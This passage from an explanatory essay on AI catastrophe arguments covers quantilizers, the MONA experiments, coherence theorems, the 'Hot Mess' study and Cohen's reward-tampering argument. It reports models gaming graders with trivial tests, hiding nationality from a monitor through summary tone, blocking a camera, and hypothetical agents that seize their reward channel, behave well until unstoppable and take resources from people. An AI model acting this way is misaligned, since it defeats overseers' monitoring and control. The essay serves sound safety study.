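One response is to stop searching early. A *satisficer* takes the first plan it finds that scores above a fixed threshold. With the same random errors and a threshold of 2, it considers about 44 plans on average to find one that qualifies, and that plan is overrated by about 2.4, even if the system could have considered a million. The threshold is hard to choose, because setting it too low allows poor plans and setting it too high requires almost as much searching as a maximiser does. The rule also allows extreme plans. Muting the alarm keeps ten experiments running, which satisfies a threshold of eight, so a satisficer that found this plan first would carry it out.

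Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2015) proposes a design that controls more precisely how unusual the system's choices can be. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a human technician might take. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it acts as the technician would in the best-scoring 1% of cases.

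The safety guarantee follows in two lines. Let b(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. Discarding everything outside the top fraction can multiply the probability of a remaining action by at most 1/q, so

expected harm ≤ Σ c(a) × b(a)/q = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm.

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful. If a technician's ordinary behaviour would cause a ruinous accident one time in a million, a quantilizer based on that behaviour with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000. A quantilizer also limits the optimiser's curse. In the example where every plan is really worth 0, the plans in the top 1 per cent score about 2.7 on average, however many plans there are.

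The guarantee depends on how safe ordinary behaviour is. If people cause the accident one time in 1,000, the same quantilizer might cause it one time in ten. Seeking outstanding results also weakens the guarantee. If only one in a billion of the actions people might take would lead to a cure for some disease, q has to be near one in a billion to find it with any regularity, and the bound then rules out almost nothing. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee as well. A system that makes ten successive choices, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times more likely than it would ordinarily be. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the designer then needs a believable source of ordinary plans.

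In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), Alex Turner objected to a different part of the planning loop. Many proposals for safe AI have one part of a system search for plans that another part, the *grader*, will rate highly. Turner argued that such a system is looking for high ratings rather than good results. If any plan would fool the grader, the system has a reason to find it, and making the grader cleverer only makes such a plan harder to find. He preferred training a system to value the result itself. An assistant that valued cold samples would have no reason to choose a plan that merely made an evaluator believe they were cold.

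Turner's distinction helps identify designs in which a planner works against its own evaluator, but an agent still has to evaluate plans. The assistant that values cold samples must judge which of its plans will keep them cold, and if it picks the plan that looks best to it, it will overrate that plan for the reason given above. Turner answers that an agent that cares about the samples would see this as a danger and take care not to fool itself. That seems right for a person, but it is less clear how anyone would train a network to do it.

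### Caring about how things are done

A scoring rule can depend on more than the outcome of a plan. A person might refuse to lie even when a lie would lead to a better result, and a machine could in principle score plans the same way. Byrnes calls a preference *consequentialist* if it depends on the state of the world after a course of action has ended, or long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way.

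In a comment on his essay, he imagines a superintelligent AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock the person away somewhere safe, seize power, and hand it over later. An AI that wanted the person to *keep* power throughout could not follow that plan. It would presumably let the person correct it, because overruling them would already be a failure.

Ngo had raised a similar possibility in the 2021 debate, suggesting that an AI might as plausibly end up with a rough goal like obedience as with one like making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that the world is too complicated for rules. A simple goal can produce all the complicated behaviour needed to reach it, whereas an equally effective rulebook would need an unmanageable number of instructions for different situations. Ngo accepted this. It is a reason not to replace goals with rules altogether, but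 a much weaker objection to a system that has goals and also a few firm preferences about how to pursue them. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who read along, commented that people like others to follow rules, even at some loss of competence, because this makes them easier to trust.

Byrnes expects any superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because wanting an ambitious outcome is the best way to get it. He thinks it could also have other kinds of preferences, and he considers three reasons someone might expect those to disappear.

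AIs that care only about outcomes might outcompete those with scruples. Byrnes replies that the first superintelligence will probably be able to prevent rivals from arising, and that it can do so without being a pure consequentialist. He compares it to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who like everyone else cared about more than outcomes. This reply depends on Byrnes's expectation that a single system will get far ahead of the rest.

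It might also happen inside the AI, if its preferences about outcomes gradually crowded out its other preferences as it reflected on them. Byrnes knows of no compelling argument that this would happen. He thinks people often picture the other preferences as rules that the AI grudgingly obeys while looking for loopholes, but someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their full intelligence to be one.

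Byrnes takes the argument from training most seriously. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, which may be a system that pursues reward by any available means. He calls this "real and scary" for the reward functions that engineers normally use. He hopes that a different kind, closer to whatever gives people compassion, would avoid the problem, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

A commenter objected that an AI that preferred not to commit murder *itself* might build a successor without that preference, whereas an AI that wanted more people to stay alive would want its successor to want the same. The commenter compared the first preference to disgust at picking up insects, since most people are happy to let someone else do it. Byrnes answered that a wish for the world to keep some property continuously does not refer to the AI itself, so it would carry over to a successor. He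 was less certain about a wish like being a good friend, although he noted that building a robot to kill a friend would still make someone a bad friend.

The same commenter complained that Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, and said Yudkowsky never claimed that advanced AIs would care only about future outcomes. Byrnes added a caveat to the essay. The two sides may disagree less than the essay suggests, since the commenter also expects advanced AIs to have mixed preferences. They still differ on whether such preferences would survive once the system can redesign itself, and no experiment has tested this. Some authors try to settle the question with theorems about coherent choice, which the next section examines.

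### How far ahead the goal reaches

Systems can also differ in how much they value outcomes far in the future. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually set this with γ, the factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose a system can either earn 1 unit of reward per step indefinitely, or spend ten steps earning nothing, perhaps acquiring computing power, and earn 2 units per step from then on. The first option is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The second is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so it is better only if 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be greater than about 0.933.

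A small change in γ makes a large difference to how much preparation is worthwhile. The longest worthwhile detour of this kind is six steps when γ is 0.9, 68 steps at 0.99, and 692 at 0.999. A step may be a millisecond or a month, so the same γ can make one system favor almost immediate rewards and another plan far ahead. A fixed deadline also limits how much preparation is worthwhile. If a system does not discount but stops after 20 steps, the ten-step detour yields the same total reward as no detour.

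A short horizon makes it pointless to accumulate power slowly, which weakens premise 4, the claim that most wrong goals make power and survival useful. But a short horizon does not protect against harmful actions that quickly help achieve the goal. For example, the laboratory assistant mutes the alarm even though its goal expires on Tuesday morning.

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define a long-term planning agent as one designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its goal or its reward. Testing would not solve the problem, they argue, because a capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave the agent a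 real chance to escape human control would be dangerous to run. They propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to make them.

The argument about testing assumes a system that can tell when people are watching and has a reason to wait. It therefore does not apply to weaker systems, which people can still test usefully. The definition also covers only systems deliberately built to plan for the long term. A network might learn to do this without being designed to, and a regulator would have trouble recognising that.

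METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the word "horizon" for a separate measure, the *time horizon*. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI system attempt the same tasks. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. A system with a ten-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance of finishing a job that would take a person ten hours, though the system itself may need only a few minutes.

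METR's figure measures ability, not how far into the future outcomes affect the system's choices. A system might finish a ten-hour job and have no preference about what happens afterwards, or it might care about the next century but fail at a task that takes a person an hour. Training can link the two, because a system rewarded only at the end of a long task learns to choose early steps for their effect on the final result. Even then, that reward doesn't require the system to care about anything after the task ends.

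### Training a system to look only one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can separate useful foresight from the pursuit of distant reward. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains a system as if γ were 0, so that each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. To make the system useful on longer tasks, an overseer adds a second reward for actions that seem likely to help later, without waiting to see what happens. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only plans that look sensible to the overseer.

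MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that an inadequate program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, even though its steps were rated in the same way.

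In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

Under ordinary RL, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to pass the information on through the tone of its summary. It wrote approvingly of the low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's performance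 collapsed. The swap did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

The monitor did little to cause this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

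The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent could push two boxes towards a hole. The agent earned a point for each box that went in, but a camera ended the game as soon as it detected one falling. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, but the one-step agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning length at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

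The results suggest that a long training horizon can cause a hack by itself, since the system received the same ratings whether the horizon was long or short. But the settings were small and artificial. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed every environment to contain a tempting hack. They also prompted the programming model to write bad code at first, so that training could improve it.

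MONA stops working if the overseer bases approval on results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish each case and based approval on how well it did. The trained model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time for the frozen copy to detect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who relied on a prediction market could make the same mistake if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score.

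MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. It could also try to deceive the overseer about its current action, because that would be rewarded immediately. A system that had acquired long-term aims from another part of its training might keep them, since MONA removes only the incentive that RL would have added.

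Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, where they think better monitoring should come first. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, but it would also limit what those systems could learn. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program played a brilliant move that leading players at first took for a blunder. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn to play that move, because no overseer would have approved it.

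## Whether a capable system must act like a utility maximiser

Premise 2 of the catastrophe argument is that the system's choices fit a stable goal. A well-known argument for this premise relies only on the system's capability, not on how people built or trained it. The argument is that a capable agent won't keep giving away things it values for nothing, that an agent that avoids this must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that such an agent will therefore pursue a goal. Omohundro published an early version, and Yudkowsky developed it.

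### The four axioms

The mathematics comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Their theorem relies on four axioms about the agent's preferences:

1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
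2. *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as it gets the same thing in both cases when the chance doesn't come off.
4. *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is good enough for it to prefer the gamble to B, and some other gamble between them is bad enough for it to prefer B.

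If an agent satisfies all four, each outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. If it violates any of them, no such numbers exist.

Suppose the laboratory assistant from the earlier example likes a finished experiment best, a delayed one less and a ruined one least. The finished experiment gets a utility of 1 and the ruined one gets 0. If the assistant is indifferent between a guaranteed delay and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of finishing and a 30 per cent chance of ruin, the delayed experiment gets 0.7. Completeness means the assistant can compare the delay with every such gamble, and continuity means it is indifferent between the delay and some such gamble. Independence allows the same numbers to be used for more complicated gambles.

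The theorem is not about losses, and it does not restrict what the agent wants. To apply it to AI, people need a separate reason to expect a capable system to satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.

### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A and a dollar. A trader sells it C for A and one cent, then B for C and one cent, then A for B and one cent. The agent now has A again, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds, it has A and one cent. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

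From examples like this, people infer that any agent that violates the axioms is open to a sure loss. They reason that capable systems will avoid sure losses and so will look like expected-utility maximisers. Since a maximiser consistently steers towards whatever its utility function ranks highest, they conclude that capable systems will be goal-directed. Critics have attacked every step.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

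Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI usually cite and found none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer, since it links maximising expected utility to avoiding policies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

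In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness. The case for the axioms therefore depends largely on whether an agent can safely leave two options unranked.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

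A careless agent with a gap can lose out. Suppose it owns the egg and knows that it can swap the egg for the album, then pay one dollar to swap the album back for the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg with one dollar less, so it might make both swaps and end up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this. The agent must never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It may still swap the egg for the album, but it can't then pay the fee to get the egg back, so it keeps the album. The rule doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, because it never preferred having the egg and paying the fee to having the album.

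Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the rule did. It would have to forbid some option B because B is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier, and leave only C, which the agent likes even less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Every result of giving up A would then be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

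Knowing the offers in advance matters because an agent might otherwise give up A expecting something just as good, but that offer could fall through and leave only options worse than A. The rule would then forbid all of them. Thornley answers that a loss caused by poor information need not indicate a defect in the agent's preferences.

In the comments, Shah argued that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" oddly, since theorems normally start from assumptions. He offered a short one of his own: if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out circular preferences does not guarantee a utility function. They eventually agreed on the mathematics, but Shah thought the more important missing assumption was that the AI has preferences at all.

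Other writers argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would commit in advance to choices that fill them, and so would become a maximiser after all. Thornley replied that they had considered only one decision rule, under which the agent has several rankings and refuses any trade that is a loss on any one of them, regardless of what it turned down before. His own rule takes what it turned down into account, so the agent may refuse the egg with the fee today because it once gave up the egg, yet accept it tomorrow in a fresh choice. No utility function over the objects alone would predict this. Such gaps are also relevant to whether an agent resists shutdown. A later section discusses Thornley's separate theorem on that subject.

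### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

The philosopher Adam Bales points out a further problem with the continuity axiom, which is that an agent can violate it without suffering a sure loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some outcome, and still pay a penny to avoid a risk of 0.01 per cent, or any smaller one. This looks strange, but the agent gets a real reduction in risk each time.

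Bales also doubts that general AI would avoid exploitation even where the axioms do protect against it. He compares AI systems to company boards, which compete in ruthless markets and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so its preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Companies still vote this way, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small or because voting has other advantages.

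A circular preference harms an agent only if somebody notices it, wants to exploit it and can supply the goods. An agent that satisfied the axioms would still be vulnerable to the ordinary ways people take advantage of one another, such as fraud, threats and superior knowledge of a market.

Consistency also has disadvantages. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, and the effort spent on making preferences consistent could go into something else, such as understanding finance. An AI might even have reason not to make its successor more consistent. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would consider a waste of money because it prefers C.

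Bales accepts the weaker claim that the danger of exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. That may be enough for the catastrophe argument, because a system that traded inconsistently in fruit but consistently in computing power could still pursue a stable goal where it mattered.

### How any behaviour can count as maximising

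In 2018 Shah attacked the step from maximising expected utility to having a goal. Take any system, and let π be its policy. A *history* h is the full record of what the system has observed and done. Now define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Any system perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1, the highest possible value, to exactly what the system does. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. The agent in the money pump can also escape criticism, because it may have wanted to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, in that order, paying a cent each time.

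If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, you can't predict how a system will behave just from knowing that it is a maximiser. In particular, you can't conclude that it will gather resources, since the twitching robot is also a maximiser and gathers none.

A natural reply is that a utility function should be about simple states of the world, such as which fruit the agent owns and how much money it has. Under that restriction, an agent that pays to trade in a circle is plainly worse off. Yudkowsky defends something close to this, arguing that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalise a system for running in circles, and so will remove a preference for histories that contain them.

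That is a good reason to expect some systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train them and does not follow from the axioms alone. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he wrote the essay to show that this conclusion needs support from something other than the theorem. Restricting utility to snapshots of the world would also exclude many ordinary wishes, including the preferences about process discussed in the previous section.

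Brangus, a writer on the LessWrong forum, suggested a different fix in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. On this account, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected-utility maximiser. A program that predicts the twitching robot can just print "twitch" repeatedly, and adding a utility function and a model of the world would only make it longer. But the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to work out which move would help it win.

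Brangus also offered a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you can predict it best by treating it as a maximiser. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet those laptops pose no threat of a takeover. This objection is strong against the looser version but has less force against the shortest-program test, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows about computers. Another reader found a practical difficulty with both tests. Applying either one to a proposed AI design requires working out how the system would behave, and once you know that, you can check directly whether it would deceive anyone.

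### A pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted Shah's logic but argued that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on its internal workings, so inventing a utility function that fits its actions does not show that it is coherent.

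Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a better membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time it compares them, it has a reason to change its own preferences, because they make it waste money that it values.

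Grace thinks incentives could make systems more coherent in three ways. Systems may modify themselves, designers and selection procedures may favour coherent systems because they waste less, and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the result to resemble the original system with fewer internal conflicts. For example, a program that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. It is much less likely to develop a preference for one intricate sequence of trades. She concludes that systems that become more coherent will usually also become more goal-directed, because internal conflict wastes effort.

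She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Grace, lists conditions necessary for a system to correct itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough for it to bother, and it must respond to that loss by becoming more coherent. It could instead accept losing the money because it approved of every trade.

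Ngo replied that Grace had not explained what it would mean for a real machine to have these internal preferences. When she tried to define them, she relied on a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes, which is again a description of behaviour, so Shah's construction still applies. He compared utility to the "health points" that video game characters lose when they are injured. Health points are clearly related to health, and you could prove theorems about them, but they wouldn't explain how a liver works. Another reader answered that health points would be very useful to a doctor deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that they would mislead a doctor trying to design an artificial liver, and that people make the same mistake when they reason about the design of general AI in terms of utility.

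Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah accepts that a system which already cares about something has a reason to pursue it more consistently. He thinks the weaker step is from being intelligent to caring about anything, and gave the 2020 language model GPT-3 as an example where it was unclear whether the system did. The pressure Grace describes could therefore strengthen a goal that a system already has, but something else, most obviously training, has to supply the goal.

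### How consistent language models' errors are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to get at the question by experiment. They carried out the work in a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They asked whether models that fail do so by steadily pursuing the wrong target or by behaving erratically, as people often do. Their method gives a system the same task many times and divides its average error into two parts:

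error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as total variance divided by total error, each summed over all the questions. This statistical measure is different from coherence in the sense of fitting one utility function.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so the error all comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A third system alternates between 11 and 15. Its average answer is 13, which gives a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence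 is 4/13, or about 0.31.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions meant to reveal unsafe attitudes. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For the software, they compared the list of tests a repair passed with a perfect list. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question.

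Error-incoherence was higher for groups of questions that the models reasoned about for longer, and for software repairs that took more actions. Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the half with longer reasoning.

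Model size had no consistent effect on the share of errors due to variance. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and variance accounted for a smaller share of them on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to copy the steps of a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. In a separate survey, one group ranked humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and other groups ranked them by how coherent their behaviour seemed. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

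Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an aim that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry. But they worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system would become very consistent at pursuing the wrong target, so they conclude that research on badly specified rewards matters more.

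### Whether the measure captures goals

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, RobertM objected that error-incoherence is weak evidence about whether a system has a coherent goal. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence close to 1, because nearly all its error comes from variance. But it would hardly make any errors, and it could competently pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a rock would be perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time.

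RobertM also accused the researchers of emphasising the model-size results that suited their thesis, although larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments. He considered the small networks irrelevant to misaligned AI because their bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong aim.

One of the researchers replied that the team agreed with some of these points. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The researcher also acknowledged that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and said the study had not measured whether errors within a single attempt are related.

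That omission matters a great deal for premise 2. Suppose an agent keeps its experiments running by muting the alarm on one attempt and locking out the technician on the next. Its actions differ, but both serve the same goal. An agent might also settle on a different wrong goal on each attempt and pursue it relentlessly until it finishes. Its error-incoherence measured across attempts could be high, even though the agent was dangerously single-minded in each one.

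A second critic on the forum questioned whether longer reasoning causes the variation. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a longer one can support more. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers for any model, because of the questions themselves. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

In another experiment, the researchers tested cause more directly by giving the models a larger reasoning budget. This slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning does not always make errors less consistent. The researchers suggest that larger budgets may help models notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, but a system that acts in the world often cannot try again.

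The strongest result is the correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent errors across several models and kinds of task. It weakens the idea that these models mostly fail by steadily pursuing one wrong answer. But nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believed there was little wrong with the targets. The experiments also date from the summer of 2025, and companies have since released far more capable models. A direct test of premise 2 would put one system in many situations and check whether a single aim predicted its choices, especially where pursuing that aim meant doing worse at the assigned task.

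## Reward: why a system might take control of its own feedback

Premise 3 of the catastrophe argument is that training leaves the system with a wrong goal. The laboratory assistant had a wrong goal because someone forgot to mention gas, so a more careful designer might have avoided the problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent could acquire a dangerous goal even if its designers measured exactly what they cared about. Reward reaches the agent through physical equipment, and the agent may learn to pursue a high reading on that equipment instead of what it measures.

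### The box and the camera

Their example is a magic box with a display that always shows how good the world is, compared with how good it could be, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can write a complete model of the real world for the agent, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

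In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn an instruction in words, such as "make the world better", into a rule for choosing actions, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Developers now routinely give language models goals in ordinary words, but they use rewards to train the models to follow those words, so the same problem could arise with those rewards.

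If nothing has come between the box and the camera, the agent's records fit two hypotheses equally well. The *display hypothesis* is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *camera hypothesis* is that reward equals the number the camera picks up. Other hypotheses also fit, such as that reward equals the number travelling down a particular wire, but the argument needs only the first two.

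The agent can test the display and camera hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent has written 0.9 on the paper. The display hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The equipment delivers 0.9, so the agent drops the display hypothesis. The designers would regard that 0.9 as an error, but the agent can judge the hypotheses only by the rewards it receives. No such test could refute the camera hypothesis, because the reward does arrive through the camera.

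A planner will run the test if it has enough time left to use the answer. Suppose it can get a reward of 0.6 per step by improving the world, and it gives the camera hypothesis a one in ten chance of being right, in which case it could get 1 per step with a piece of paper. Knowing the answer would then add an average of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per step. If running the test means giving up 3 units of reward, the expected gain makes up for the loss after 75 steps, so an agent that planned only ten steps ahead would not run it.

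After the test, the agent plans to keep the camera's reading at 1 for as long as possible. It has no further reason to improve the world, except where that protects the reading. If it had kept the display hypothesis, it would have tried to raise the number on the box, which in this example means making the world better. Cohen adds that it might still have sought power to do that.

The designers could cover the lens themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. But the agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals the camera's reading unless someone is pressing the button. Enough exceptions of this kind might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never takes it seriously. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

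### The six assumptions

Cohen defends the argument's assumptions one by one in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, and this includes hypotheses about where its reward comes from. A system that only follows learned habits would violate this.
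2. It plans sensibly under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth paying for. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates this. It considers many plausible models of the world and judges each course of action by whichever model predicts the worst result, so it avoids doing anything very new. A quantilizer would also violate it, but Cohen worries that this design may not allow very high capability.
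3. It does not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. A program that has only ever played chess would probably violate this, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records wins.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply. A myopic agent would violate this, because a test takes up much of the short period it cares about. So would an agent that no longer receives rewards and knows it, since no test could then tell the hypotheses apart.
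5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it. Cohen's proposed exception is an agent sealed in a room with its operator. It can only display text, and it stops earning reward before the operator leaves, so nothing that it caused outside would increase its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. A system about as capable as a person would violate this.

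An agent that stopped receiving rewards would still be uncertain what its past rewards had measured. Cohen expects it to pursue both possibilities at once. In the example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, but it would also devote vast resources to raising the number on the box. He considers stopping the rewards potentially promising, although the agent would be less able to refine its understanding of its goal. Many deployed language models have frozen parameters, but they may still receive scores and other information about their goals while they work, so they are not necessarily agents of this kind.

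Cohen accepts in his essay that many advanced agents may violate an assumption. He uses deliberately optimistic estimates, including a 40 per cent chance that at least 40 per cent of the relevant agents would violate the second assumption. But he gives only a 10 per cent chance that all of them would violate at least one of the six. He adds this to his estimates for laws, enforcement and other ways of avoiding disaster, and gets at most a 61 per cent chance of survival, or at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total depends on his personal judgements about politics as well as technology, and he treats catastrophe as certain once someone runs an agent that satisfies all six assumptions.

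### From a covered lens to human extinction

Covering a lens harms nobody directly, but people would notice and switch the agent off, which would end its reward. Cohen therefore expects an advanced agent to do nothing suspicious until people can no longer stop it. His interviewers suggested that the agent might more easily edit the computer memory that stores its reward. Cohen replied that it would still have to protect the computer from anyone who wanted to repair it.

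Other threats remain even when people can't interfere. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives the example of a comet. Suppose the agent expects one unit of reward a year for a million years, with a one in a million chance of losing all of it. Reducing that chance to one in ten million raises its expected total by 0.9. If the agent gives no weight to saving energy, it has a reason to use any amount of energy on this improvement, and then on the next, smaller one. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, describes the result as competition for energy that leaves people with none for growing food. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

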